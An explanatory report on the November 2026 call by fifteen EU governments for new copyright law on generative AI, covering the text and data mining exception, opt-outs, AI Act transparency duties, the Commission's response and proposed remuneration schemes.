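# Responses to the November 2026 call by fifteen EU states for new copyright law on AI

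## What did the fifteen governments ask for, and which rules did they want changed?

On 20 November 2026, at a meeting of the EU's culture ministers in Brussels, Germany and fourteen other member states jointly asked the European Commission to propose new EU legislation on copyright and artificial intelligence "as soon as possible". The Commission is the EU's executive body, and almost every EU law has to begin with a proposal from it.

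The request stems from a dispute over generative AI, such as chatbots, image generators and music generators. Developers train these systems on very large collections of text, pictures and recordings, much of which is under copyright. Many authors, musicians and publishers object that companies take this material without asking or paying. AI companies reply that EU law already lets them copy it, within limits. The 2019 Copyright Directive (Directive 2019/790) and the 2024 AI Act set those limits. The directive is the EU's main copyright law for digital uses, and lawmakers adopted it more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

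The governments want rights holders (those who own the copyright or a related right in a work) to receive fair payment when AI companies use their works. They also want AI companies to disclose more about their training data, rights holders to have better means of enforcing their existing rights, and AI companies to keep lawful access to protected content. Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, attributes the demand for payment to the states jointly and the other three demands to Wolfram Weimer, the German minister of state for culture and the media, who pushed the initiative forward at the meeting.

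Weimer's argument was mostly about pay. *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (Schlinger, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry" (translated). He added that anyone who uses the results of other people's work and talent must respect them and pay appropriately. He said that creators needed transparency above all for this, along with strong copyright and fair conditions of competition. His office called the request an important step towards European rules that could secure such payment.

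According to the headline of the German government's press release, fourteen EU states are joining a German initiative to protect "the digital space", with copyright and the protection of minors in the media as the two top priorities. The November request itself is about copyright. Hesse lists age limits for social media and Weimer's wish for TikTok to have European owners as separate topics of the same meeting.

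### Who signed

Press accounts name six of the fifteen signatories. Schlinger lists Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands and Spain, and Hesse adds Poland. On 17 November, three days before the meeting, Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) counted eleven governments, including Germany. Four more therefore joined by the 20th, but neither Schlinger nor Hesse says which ones or why.

Eight states had already put the matter on the agenda of the culture ministers' May meeting: Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. They did so in a note of 8 May, the Council of the EU's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026). (The Council is where ministers from the national governments meet and vote.) The note begins with a resolution on copyright and generative AI that the European Parliament had adopted on 10 March with 460 votes in favour.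 In the debate on 12 May, the Spanish culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, raised three legal issues, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*, including the need to clarify the scope of the provision that allows people to copy protected works under certain conditions.

Germany, Austria and Spain signed both the May note and the November call. The other five May signatories could plausibly be among the nine unnamed states in November, though their May signatures don't prove it. France, the Netherlands and Poland did not sign the May note. *AI and Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) described France as barely involved in the May debate, with its culture minister absent, but six months later France signed the call.

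Governments had been discussing the subject for longer than that. In late 2024 the state then chairing the Council surveyed the others and summarised their answers in the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative Artificial Intelligence and copyright* (2024). The Council of the EU recorded that, in a further exchange in 2025, a majority of the states that responded wanted immediate further action, including on pay and licensing. A few preferred caution about new measures on transparency and licensing. In that sense, the fifteen states were restating an earlier majority view in November, this time under their own names and with a demand for legislation.

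The Commission does not have to do what the fifteen governments ask, and no AI company acquired a new duty on 20 November. As Hesse notes, new duties could follow only from a Commission proposal that passes through the EU's legislative procedure, which has its own voting rules. The Commission was already reviewing this area. Its consultation on copyright, which The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) covered in September, had closed on 3 November.

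Neither Schlinger nor Hesse reports a demand to rewrite any particular article of law. But each of the governments' four aims concerns an existing rule, and it is hard to see what they want changed without knowing how those rules work.

### When training counts as copying

EU copyright law gives authors control over certain acts, which include copying but not training a model. Article 2 of the 2001 InfoSoc Directive gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit temporary or permanent reproduction of their works, by any means, in whole or in part. A company therefore needs permission to save a poem to a disk, unless an exception applies, but a person can read the poem on a screen and learn from it without permission.

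Training involves several such copies. The developer first uses a program called a crawler to visit and save web pages. The developer then removes menus, advertisements and duplicates and stores the cleaned text in a dataset, which makes a second copy. During training, software cuts the text into short fragments and passes them in batches through the chips' memory, making working copies that may last only moments. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, known as weights, so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next fragment. The 2001 directive exempts temporary copies only if they are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own. A stored training dataset is hard to fit within that exemption.

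An opinion at the EU's highest court supports this reading. The case, Like Company v Google, began when a Hungarian publisher complained about Google's chatbot Gemini using its news articles to answer questions. On 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026) wrote in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that using protected works to train large language models involves acts of reproduction. An advocate general is an independent adviser to the Court of Justice, and the judges may decide otherwise.

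Training produces a file of weights, and it is harder to say whether that file is itself a copy of anything. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that it can be, treating song lyrics that a model had memorised as copies inside the model. GEMA, the German collecting society that licenses music for many rights holders at once, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce nearly word for word.

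### The mining exception and the opt-out

A copy made without permission is lawful if an exception covers it. The relevant exception, for text and data mining, is in Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. Article 2 defines mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data in digital form "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 allows research organisations such as universities, and institutions such as libraries and museums, to copy works they have lawful access to in order to mine them for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out of this, and any contract term that forbids it is unenforceable.

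Article 4 allows anyone, including commercial companies, to copy lawfully accessible works for mining, whatever the purpose, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. This does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material on the open web. This reservation is known as the opt-out. Mining is allowed by default, so the rights holder has to act to prevent it.

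Neither article provides for payment. Under the directive's preamble, member states should not provide compensation for uses under the mining exceptions, on the ground that the harm to rights holders would be minimal. That reasoning is based on an exception limited to scientific research, which describes Article 3 much better than Article 4. The passage is an obstacle for any government that wants AI companies to pay for works whose rights holders have not opted out, which is one reason the signatories turned to the Commission instead of legislating at home.

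Some argue that Article 4 does not cover the training of generative AI, because lawmakers in 2019 had in mind analysis, such as searching medical papers for trends, and not the production of new songs and articles that compete with the old ones. But the article's wording is broad, and the AI Act requires model developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if the article did not apply to them.

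Szpunar also addressed this dispute. Every exception in EU copyright law must pass the three-step test. It must apply only in special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rights holder. A songwriter or a newspaper would expect to win on the second and third steps, because an AI system can produce substitutes for their work. Szpunar found no such conflict and no unreasonable prejudice, and concluded that the test "does not call for a different interpretation" of the exception. If the Court agrees, rights holders will have trouble persuading judges to narrow Article 4, and anyone who wants it narrower will need new legislation.

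The first difficulty with the opt-out is its form. The most common tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator lists the crawlers that should stay away and the pages they should avoid. It dates from the 1990s, applies to a whole site or folder rather than a single work, and cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Other owners put a reservation in a page's metadata or in the terms and conditions. Two Hamburg courts differed over reservations in terms and conditions, in a case that a photographer brought against LAION, a German non-profit that compiled a large set of links to images for AI training. In 2024 the lower court leaned towards accepting a reservation in ordinary prose as machine-readable, since AI can now read prose. In December 2025 the appeal court declined to accept such a reservation for a download made in 2021.

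Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind the best-known licences for free sharing, opposes a right to remuneration from AI companies, but it also criticises the opt-out. Its *Key Issues* (2026), submitted to the Commission's consultation a month before the November request, listed much the same faults: there is no agreed standard, crawlers do not comply with existing tools such as robots.txt, and users struggle to work out whether a work is under copyright and what its owner has reserved. The organisation proposed a common standard and an EU register of opt-outs.

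### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Two of the duties in Article 53 concern copyright, though the Act does not change who may copy what. Both have applied to new models since August 2025.

Under the first, a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, with state-of-the-art technology where necessary. According to the Act's preamble, this applies to any provider that sells its model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. This is meant to prevent companies from gaining an advantage by training in a country with looser rules.

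The second duty is to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template that the Commission's AI Office issued in July 2025. Providers must list the main datasets and, for material they collected from the web, the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. Providers do not have to list the individual works used. The Act's drafters wanted a summary broad enough to help rights holders while protecting trade secrets, and the template reflects that compromise.

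The Commission enforces both duties and can fine providers. A songwriter whose work a company has copied unlawfully must still sue under copyright law in a national court.

### One lyric under these rules

Suppose a songwriter owns all the rights in a new song and posts the lyrics on her website, where anyone can read them.

In the first version of the story, she does nothing else, and an AI company's crawler saves the page. Saving it is a reproduction, so the company needs her permission or an exception. Article 4 provides one because the page is lawfully accessible, the company copies it for automated analysis, and she has not reserved her rights. The company may keep the lyric in its dataset for as long as it needs it, and does not have to pay her or tell her. If the chatbot later prints her chorus for a user, she may have a claim, because Article 4 covers copying for analysis but not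 delivering the work to the public. She normally has no claim if the chatbot writes new songs in her style, because copyright does not protect style.

The demand for fair payment addresses cases like hers, in which a company has a commercial product that her work helped to build, no one has broken the law, and she has received nothing. More transparency or stricter enforcement would not change that outcome. Getting her paid would require changing the exception or adding a right to payment alongside it.

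In the second version she adds a machine-readable opt-out. A commercial developer now needs a licence from her to copy the page, and she can refuse or, as is usual, charge for it. A university may still copy the lyric for research under Article 3. But a developer that wants millions of texts has little reason to negotiate over one, and the Council's 2025 summary describes contracts in this area as limited and fragmented.

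Her opt-out also covers less than she might expect. Fans may copy her lyrics onto other sites whose operators have not reserved any rights. She can argue that her reservation applies to the song wherever it appears, but a crawler that checks a fan site's robots.txt file will not find it there. An opt-out also does not remove a lyric from a model that a company has already trained.

If the company ignored the songwriter's opt-out, it has infringed her copyright, but to sue she must first show that the lyric was in the training data. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that claimants can mostly show this only when the work is recognisable in the system's output. GEMA could show it because the lyrics appeared in ChatGPT's output. If the songwriter's lyric isn't recognisable in the output, she cannot prove it was used. The public summary probably won't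 help her, because a personal website is unlikely to be among a crawler's largest sources. Like Company had a similar problem in its case against Google. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that the publisher's articles had been used to train Gemini.

Copyright is also territorial, so if the company made its copies on servers in the United States, her lawyers must first establish that European law applies to those copies. The AI Act does require such a company to respect opt-outs, but only the Commission can act on a breach of that duty.

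The demands for transparency and enforcement address this second account, and for them the case for an entirely new law is somewhat weaker. The AI Office wrote the template for training summaries and could ask for more detail without waiting for Parliament and the Council, at least within the Act's limits on trade secrets. A common technical standard for opt-outs would not require rewriting the directive either. But shifting the burden of proof, so that a company had to show it had not used a work, would need legislation.

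The fourth demand, continued lawful access for AI companies, is hard to reconcile with the first. If developers always needed the songwriter's permission, she could demand a price, but she could also refuse, and developers would lose access to whatever owners withheld. If the law instead let companies copy and obliged them to pay, they would keep their access, but she could no longer refuse. The governments did not choose between the two in their November request, as Schlinger and Hesse report it. Some soon leaned towards the second. A German paper that became known on 27 November would tie payment to what AI systems produce. On 3 December, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026), thirteen states asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to remuneration when someone uses a creator's work to develop AI.

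## How did the European Commission respond?

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was not known to have replied publicly to the November request. It may have replied at the meeting, since a commissioner normally attends Council meetings and answers the ministers. But Schlinger, writing three days after the meeting, quoted only Weimer, his office and representatives of rights holders. Neither Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology and copyright, nor Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for culture, is known to have commented since.

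The Commission's latest known position predates the request. By 20 November it had spent six months preparing a possible proposal on copyright and AI, and it had scheduled a package with "copyright" in its title for the first quarter of 2027. It was therefore already working on some form of what the governments requested. It is not yet known whether the package will contain a law on AI, or whether such a law would result in any creators being paid.

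### From "premature" to a planned initiative

In March 2026, Emmanuelle du Chalard, the head of the Commission's copyright unit, told an event in Brussels that it was "premature to say" whether the EU needed a new legal instrument, according to LexisNexis' *EU copyright and AI* (2026). Speaking about two weeks after Parliament adopted its resolution on copyright and AI, she suggested that better enforcement and implementation of the existing rules might be enough. LexisNexis reported that the Commission preferred enforcement and licensing to new rights, and that it was exploring a register of opt-outs.

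Seven weeks later, on 13 May, the Commission went further and published a call for evidence, a notice that outlines a plan and invites anyone to comment. It took comments until 25 June. The plan was for a "targeted initiative for a better copyright environment for European creativity and innovation". Europalov's *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon*, a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, reproduces the Commission's summary. The Commission would "consider measures" to strengthen enforcement and wanted to make licensing between rights holders and AI providers easier.

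The Commission published the call a day after the May debate in which culture ministers urged it to reopen the copyright question. The debate is very unlikely to have prompted the call, because the Commission takes longer than a day to clear such a document.

Observers disagreed about how firm a promise this was. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, an analysis from the same month, took the call as formal confirmation that the Commission was planning new legislation. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) described it more cautiously, as preparation for a "possible" targeted proposal in early 2027. MLex's reading fits the Commission's wording better. The call began an impact assessment, in which the Commission compares policy options, including doing nothing. The Commission carries out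 such assessments when it thinks a law is likely, but it can still drop the idea afterwards.

The plan covered four subjects: AI, online piracy of live events, payments for foreign sound recordings, and access to protected works for research. Wolters Kluwer compared the combination to a Christmas tree, on which everyone hangs something.

The item on sound recordings concerns the "single equitable remuneration", an existing right of performers and record producers to share a payment when, for example, a radio station plays their recording. The item is unrelated to AI training. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*, the Commission was considering whether to make this right depend on reciprocity, so that foreign musicians would receive the money only if their own country paid European musicians in the same way.

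The German government seems to have regarded the November request as part of this process. Schlinger reported that Weimer's office described it as an initiative for a "better copyright environment for creativity and innovation in Europe" (translated), which is nearly identical to the title the Commission had given its own plan in May. If the match is deliberate, the fifteen states wanted the Commission to finish the project it had started, quickly and with a law, rather than begin a new one.

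### What the Commission's options would do for creators

Two of the options in the May call directly concern AI companies. The Commission could improve rights holders' access to information about how others use their content, or make licensing easier through mediation or arbitration. MLex reports that the Commission also asked whether people need stronger protection against deepfakes.

Better information would help a songwriter who has opted out and suspects that a company copied her lyric anyway. At present she can rarely prove it. A right to ask a company whether it had used a particular work could help her much more than a longer list of web domains, which would do little for her.

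Mediation would help her in a different way. A mediator helps two parties reach an agreement but, unlike an arbitrator, cannot impose one. EU law already has a modest version of this. Article 13 of the 2019 Copyright Directive requires member states to offer an impartial body or mediators to parties who struggle to agree on licences for video-on-demand services. A similar arrangement for AI might get a developer to negotiate, but it presupposes that the developer needs a licence.

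If the songwriter has not opted out, neither better information nor mediation would get her paid. Fair payment was central to the governments' request, but the Commission's known options do not provide it for creators in her position. The measures in the Commission's published summary include neither a statutory remuneration right for AI uses nor a narrower mining exception. However, the summary is only a few sentences long, and the phrase "consider measures" could include others.

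Wolters Kluwer made the more basic objection that the Commission had treated "use of works by AI" as one activity when it is at least two. These are training and use at inference, when a finished system answers a user, often by fetching a web page and basing its answer on it.

The value of a single work is harder to work out when it is used to train a model than when a chatbot fetches it to answer a question. A developer trains a model on billions of items, many of them free of copyright, and each contributes very little. Researchers have tried to estimate how much each training example affects a model's output, but the available methods do not scale to the largest datasets. If a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one, the contribution of each original work is even harder to trace. When a chatbot fetches a newspaper article, its operator knows which article it used. Each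 answer is a separate transaction that could be priced, and the newspaper can block access if it gets no deal. Most known licensing deals involve this second kind of use, according to Wolters Kluwer.

On that analysis, mediation makes sense for chatbots that fetch articles but not for training, where payment would need something closer to a levy shared out collectively. This is somewhat overstated, because owners of large catalogues already sell training rights in bulk. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins let an AI company train on some of its non-fiction books for a fixed sum per title, if the author agreed. But the argument holds for a single songwriter or a small local newspaper, because no developer will go through mediation over so little material.

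The distinction also matters for the November request, because "fair payment when AI companies use works" could refer to fetching articles or to training. A law on fetched articles would mostly benefit news publishers, while a law on training would also benefit novelists, illustrators and musicians. Wolters Kluwer warned that if the Commission merges the two in its impact assessment, they will be very hard to separate again in the proposal.

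### The review of the 2019 directive

The Commission is also reviewing the 2019 Copyright Directive as a whole. Article 30 of the directive requires the Commission to carry out this review no sooner than 7 June 2026 and to report its main findings to Parliament and the Council.

The Commission does not seem to have been eager to publicize the evaluation. STM, the trade association of scholarly publishers, pointed out in its note *EU Commission's work programme for 2026* that the Commission had left the evaluation off its published list for 2026, although it was due that year. STM presumed that the Commission wanted to avoid putting pressure on a delicate piece of legislation.

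The call for evidence of 13 May opened both the review and the targeted initiative. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026), the review will assess whether the directive made it easier to use protected content online, improved licensing and led to a fairer market. An outside contractor will supply a supporting study. The Brussels Times' *Generative AI and piracy reshape EU copyright debate in new review* reported that a survey of interested parties was already under way in May. *Is the EU’s copyright legislation fit for purpose in the AI context?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, treats the text and data mining exceptions as part of this review.

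LIBER (2026), the European association of research libraries, was among those who answered, and published its response on 25 June, the deadline. There was no sign of a report on the directive by early December, and the Commission is not known to have set a date for one.

As of May, the review was not expected to lead the Commission to reopen the directive's text, according to Wolters Kluwer. This is awkward for the fifteen governments because the mining exception, the opt-out and the statement that states should not provide compensation are all in the directive. The Commission could still propose a separate law that gives creators a right to payment alongside the exception, or use the targeted initiative to amend the directive. But if the proposal comes early in 2027, the Commission may have to decide what to do about Article 4 before it has reported on how well the article works.

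### Opt-outs and the autumn consultation

The Commission had already begun work on one of the improvements that need no new law. In December 2025 it opened a consultation on machine-readable opt-outs, which ran into January 2026. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable signals. The Commission asked which signals were technically workable and widely used enough to qualify under the code, and it planned to publish a list and review it at least every two years.

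The exercise does not seem to have settled the matter. In May Wolters Kluwer still found no widely adopted standard, and in October Creative Commons told the Commission much the same. The EU's intellectual property office, an agency separate from the Commission, had reached a similar conclusion in a May 2025 study. In March the Commission was exploring a register of opt-outs. Unlike a list of signals, a register could let a developer recognise the songwriter's lyric on a fan's website as well as on her own, because she could register the song itself. But someone would have to build a way to match copies to entries, and developers would have to be required to check the register.

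A better standard would also not help people who never opt out. A working opt-out lets rights holders bargain but doesn't guarantee them a buyer. Wolters Kluwer argued that the opt-out mechanism has failed to give rights holders bargaining power partly because most AI developers are outside the EU, and that the AI Act's attempt to reach them had so far changed little in practice.

On 29 September the Commission opened a further consultation, aimed at the parties most affected. According to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, it built on the replies to the May call and covered AI, live-event piracy, the musicians' remuneration right and scientific research. The Commission invited rights holders, collecting societies, providers of generative AI, research organisations, consumer groups and national authorities to respond by 3 November. It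 described the EU's copyright framework as already solid and asked whether it needed strengthening through "possible" additional measures, but still did not promise to legislate.

The reply from Creative Commons suggests that the answers may differ widely. Creative Commons wanted the Commission to clarify and widen Article 3, the research exception, and to develop good practice for the AI Act's existing transparency duty. It suggested a levy for a general fund to support openly available information, with no remuneration right for individual creators. It considered copyright the wrong tool against deepfakes and preferred the law on personality rights, which protects a person's name, face and voice. The Commission is not known to have published a summary of the replies.

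National authorities were on the invitation list, so the fifteen governments could formally submit their views until 3 November. They made their joint public call seventeen days after that deadline. This was late to influence the questions, but the Commission still had to do the drafting.

### When a proposal might come, and in what form

Several accounts suggest a proposal in the first half of 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*, reported on 30 November that the Commission was expected to publish draft legislation then. Mills cited no document for the date, and the article is unreliable on timing. It describes a "mid-2027 deadline" as roughly eighteen months away, when it was about seven.

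The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), adopted on 4 November, is a better guide because it sets out what the Commission intends to propose in the coming year. In the passage on technology, the Commission promises "a broader digital transformation package" and undertakes to "support creators" and safeguard human creativity. The pledge on creators and creativity doesn't specify what the Commission must do, or by when.

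The accompanying list of new initiatives is more specific. It includes a "Digital Transformation, Simplification and Copyright package", expected in the first quarter of 2027, according to *European Commission Work Programme 2027* (Deb and McManus, 2026). That paper reviewed the list for the Northern Ireland Assembly, which follows EU legislation because some of it still applies in Northern Ireland. The Commission included the package even though it cut the number of new initiatives from 38 in 2026 to 23 in 2027.

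This supports the date better than Mills does, and moves it forward to the end of March. But neither it nor any known official page confirms that a draft law on AI and copyright will appear by then. Deb and McManus note that the list mixes legislative and non-legislative initiatives. A package is a group of documents that the Commission adopts together, and it could contain a draft law on copyright, guidance and a policy paper, or a law that deals with live-event piracy and leaves AI for later. Europalov lists the initiative as a planned directive, which member states would have to write into national law, but the Commission has not publicly fixed the legal form, and its summary on the same page does not specify one.

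The title includes the word "simplification", and cutting red tape is one of the Commission's main aims. The Commission counts twelve simplification packages so far this term and estimates that they could save 22.3 billion euros a year. New disclosure duties for AI companies would fit poorly in a package meant to reduce paperwork. A common opt-out standard would be much easier to present as simplification, because it could spare both sides work.

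The schedule is also tight. The Commission put the package on its calendar the day after the consultation closed, before it could have studied the answers. It has less than five months from then until the end of March to analyse them, finish the impact assessment, submit that to its internal review board and agree on a text. Commission proposals often slip by a quarter or more, so a delay would not be surprising.

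The Court of Justice could provide a reason for one. Its judgment in Like Company v Google will probably come some months after the advocate general's opinion of 3 November, around the time the package is due. If the judges agree with the advocate general about Article 4, the case for legislation on payment will be stronger. If they narrow the exception, developers would need many more licences, and the mediation the Commission suggested in May would become much more useful.

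The Commission's known options have not changed since 20 November. The request gives it political cover to choose a law over guidance, and makes it harder to leave AI out of the package. The request's effect on payment is harder to predict, because the governments want something the Commission had not publicly offered.

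## How would AI companies pay under the plans governments put forward next?

Two plans became public in the two weeks after the November request. On 27 November the news agency dpa reported on a German government paper proposing that AI companies pay when their systems generate content that competes with human work. On 3 December thirteen member states, led by Germany, asked the Commission to consider a statutory remuneration right, which would entitle creators by law to payment, without a contract, when someone uses their works to develop AI.

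Neither plan is binding, and neither is known to include a price. The German government would charge for what an AI system produces, whereas the thirteen states, going by the published summaries of their call, seem to have wanted payment for the use of works to build the system.

### Who signed what

The German paper is the government's reply to the Commission's autumn consultation on copyright. According to Cornelißen, the government had not published it as of 28 November. Mills writes that Germany submitted it on 27 November, but the consultation closed on 3 November, and the German reports give the 27th only as the date of dpa's story. The paper's main idea is older than the November request. Stefanie Hubig, the German justice minister, outlined it in a speech on 9 November, eleven days before the culture ministers met, though the public learned the details only afterwards.

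The December call is separate from the November one. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), which draws on the news agency AFP, describes an appeal by thirteen countries, on Germany's initiative, to revise EU copyright rules so that AI companies have to pay creators. 24 Orë's *Trembëdhjetë vende të BE-së kërkojnë që kompanitë e inteligjencës artificiale të paguajnë* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the Commission on Thursday, 3 December. Jornal de Brasília's *Treze países da UE pedem que empresas de IA remunerem criadores* (2026) includes artists, writers and musicians among the intended beneficiaries. Teraz.sk gives the most precise legal wording, mentioning a statutory right and the development of AI. No official copy had surfaced by 6 December, and the openly available summaries name only Germany as a signatory.

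Satellifacts also writes that "Brussels" had already demanded such payment. This more likely refers to the European Parliament's March resolution than to the Commission, whose known options do not include such payment.

It is not clear where the thirteen states made their call. Ministers for the internal market and industry, who normally handle copyright law, met in the Competitiveness Council that day. The Council of the EU's page on the meeting, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026), mentions debates on industrial policy, public procurement, the single market and better regulation, but none on copyright. Such summaries often leave out minor agenda items, so the call may still have come up at the meeting. The states may also have sent the Commission a letter.

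The press has put the number of states at eleven, thirteen, fourteen and fifteen. The November request had eleven backers when Euronews counted them on 17 November, and fifteen by the 20th. Fourteen is the number of states that joined Germany, so Mills miscounts in describing Germany as part of a coalition of fourteen.

Thirteen states, including Germany, backed the December call, two fewer than in November. The group has varied from one document to the next since the eight-state note of May, so the lower number does not show that two governments changed their minds. A government can support a general request for legislation without supporting a new right to payment, and in some capitals a different ministry may have had to approve the December text.

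### How the German plan would work

AI providers would have to pay when their models generate content that competes with works made by people, according to tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). Cornelißen gives texts, music and videos as examples. Schwarzkopp's *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (2026) names the music generators Suno and Udio, and Google's Lyria, as services that would have to pay.

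Hubig said the payment should apply "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output" (translated). This would go well beyond GEMA's case against OpenAI, which depended on recognisable lyrics. Under the German plan, Suno would owe money even for a song that resembles no existing song, if it competes with songs people write.

The company would pay collecting societies, which would pass the money on to rights holders. In Germany, the societies would include GEMA for music and VG Wort for texts. Germany already handles private copying this way, with manufacturers and importers of devices such as printers and phones paying the societies a levy regardless of what the buyer copies. Deutscher Kulturrat (2026), the umbrella organisation of German cultural associations, made the same comparison in June, when it suggested examining a payment for output alongside licences.

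The collecting societies had promoted the idea before the government did. At a conference in November 2025, Robert Staats of VG Wort discussed rules for input and output side by side (slides in Staats 2025, *KI Regelungsansätze*). According to Cornelißen, Staats sketched a right to payment for output even where the original work was unrecognisable, and stressed that this was a personal opinion. Cornelißen also points out that the societies would manage a potentially large new income and deduct their costs from it. That gives them an interest in the scheme, though it isn't an argument against it.

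The plan would pay only rights holders who let AI companies train on their works for free. The reports do not make clear whether a songwriter, for example, would have to actively give permission or would qualify by not opting out. If not opting out is enough, nearly everyone who has posted anything online could have a claim. If rights holders must register, far fewer people would share the money, and those who had never heard of the scheme would get nothing.

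Those who opt out would negotiate their own licences with AI companies, as they can now. Schwarzkopp mentions Warner Music's deal with Suno and Universal Music's deal with Udio. The government also wants to make it easier to opt out and to check whether companies respect the choice.

For a large record label, this is a choice between two sources of income, but the songwriter with one lyric on her website has no such choice in practice. She would do better to leave the lyric open and take her share of the collective payment. Cornelißen thinks the government wants to make that payment attractive to people like her.

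However, the arrangement has a gap if she opts out after a company has trained its model on her lyric. The model's songs may still compete with hers. As the reports describe the scheme, her opt-out would exclude her from the collective payment, and the company would not need to buy a licence for copying it had already done.

The government would also let anyone offer a model in the EU only if they could prove that they had followed EU copyright law, wherever they trained it. This would be harder to meet than the AI Act's existing requirement to have a policy for complying with that law.

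It isn't clear what a company would have to prove. If it made all its copies in the United States, it could argue that it broke no EU copyright law because none applied. For the rule to work, lawmakers would have to hold companies to EU standards for copying done elsewhere, for example by requiring them to show that they had respected opt-outs there. According to SCL's *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI* (2026), Parliament took a similar line in March, when its members wanted EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever the developer had trained it.

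Proof of this kind would help with enforcement, but it would not by itself get anyone paid. It would also be hard to produce for existing models, since a developer may not have kept records of every page it copied. Schwarzkopp doubts the government can still achieve much here, now that so many people use tools like Suno.

A separate part of the paper covers news publishers. When a chatbot searches the web and summarises an article, the reader may never visit the newspaper's site, and the newspaper loses advertising and subscription income. Mills presents the payment for output as the remedy. According to Cornelißen, the government is more cautious and wants an examination of whether EU copyright law has gaps here and whether publishers can enforce their existing right over online uses of their articles.

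### Why charge for output?

AI companies do most of their copying during training, but musicians lose income later, when, for example, an advertising agency uses a generated tune instead of commissioning one. Generating a new tune usually involves no act that copyright law covers. Durantaye, a German legal scholar, argues that foundation models, the general models on which companies build many different products, do not themselves replace human works. If that is right, it makes sense to leave training cheap and charge for the products that do replace them.

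Hubig argued that EU law applies when a system generates content in the EU, no matter where the company trained the model. She pointed to GEMA's case against Suno, in which, by her account, the Munich regional court applied US law to training in the United States. A rule that covered only training would therefore fail to reach many of the companies it was meant for.

Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, had reached much the same view a year earlier. He wanted payment for every use of AI, under the law of the country where people use it. He thought it was not enough to rely on copies inside the model, as the Munich court had done in GEMA's case against OpenAI. He also doubted that using an AI system in a country already counts as communicating the older works to the public there. If he is right, existing law gives creators no right to charge when a system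 generates a new song, and lawmakers would have to create one.

The weakness of an output payment is that what a company owes doesn't depend on what it copied. A company could train a music generator only on recordings it had bought outright and on works whose copyright had expired. Its songs would compete with human songs just as much as Suno's do. Taken literally, the German rule would make this company pay too, although it took nothing without permission. The payment would then look more like a tax on a product than compensation.

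Lawmakers could exempt such a company, but it would then have to show what it trained on, which an output payment was supposed to make unnecessary. The company, which has the records, would at least bear the burden of proof.

A similar problem arises with licences. If Suno pays Warner for its catalogue and also pays a collecting society for the songs it generates, it may be paying twice for some of the same value. The German reports do not mention any deduction for licence fees.

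### Payment for training, and licensing alone

Under a payment for training, a company would owe money for copying works to build a model. The thirteen states seem to have this in mind, if Teraz.sk's wording is accurate. Initiative Urheberrecht (2025), a German alliance of authors' and performers' organisations, published a version of it in June 2025. Its version would add a claim to payment to section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which puts the general mining exception into German law, and would reverse the burden of proof.

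The main attraction is that copyright law already covers copying, so nobody has to decide which songs or articles "compete". Payment also depends on the use of protected works, so a company that used none would owe nothing.

A payment for training has practical disadvantages. Companies can train abroad. A start-up might have to pay before it has earned anything, unless the law ties the sum to later revenue. The payment also would not cover existing models unless lawmakers made it retroactive. An output payment could cover those models from the day the law applied, because they would still be generating content. This matters to the European Parliament, which asked the Commission to look for a way to pay for past use, according to Parliament's summary of its resolution.

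SCL reports that members of Parliament also did not want a global licence that let AI companies train on everything for a flat fee. A statutory right that replaced the opt-out would come close to such a licence. The German plan would not, because rights holders could still refuse to let their work be used for training. It is unknown whether they could refuse under the thirteen states' proposal.

If governments relied on licensing alone, the law would create no new payment. AI companies and rights holders would agree on prices themselves, as Universal and Udio did. Both sides would know what they were getting, and no official would have to set a rate.

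Lawmakers could strengthen licensing without a levy. In February 2026, GEMA proposed that if an AI company failed to meet its transparency duties, the law should presume that it had used protected works. The company would then have to prove that it had not, which might cost more than buying a licence. The presumption would help only rightsholders who had opted out.

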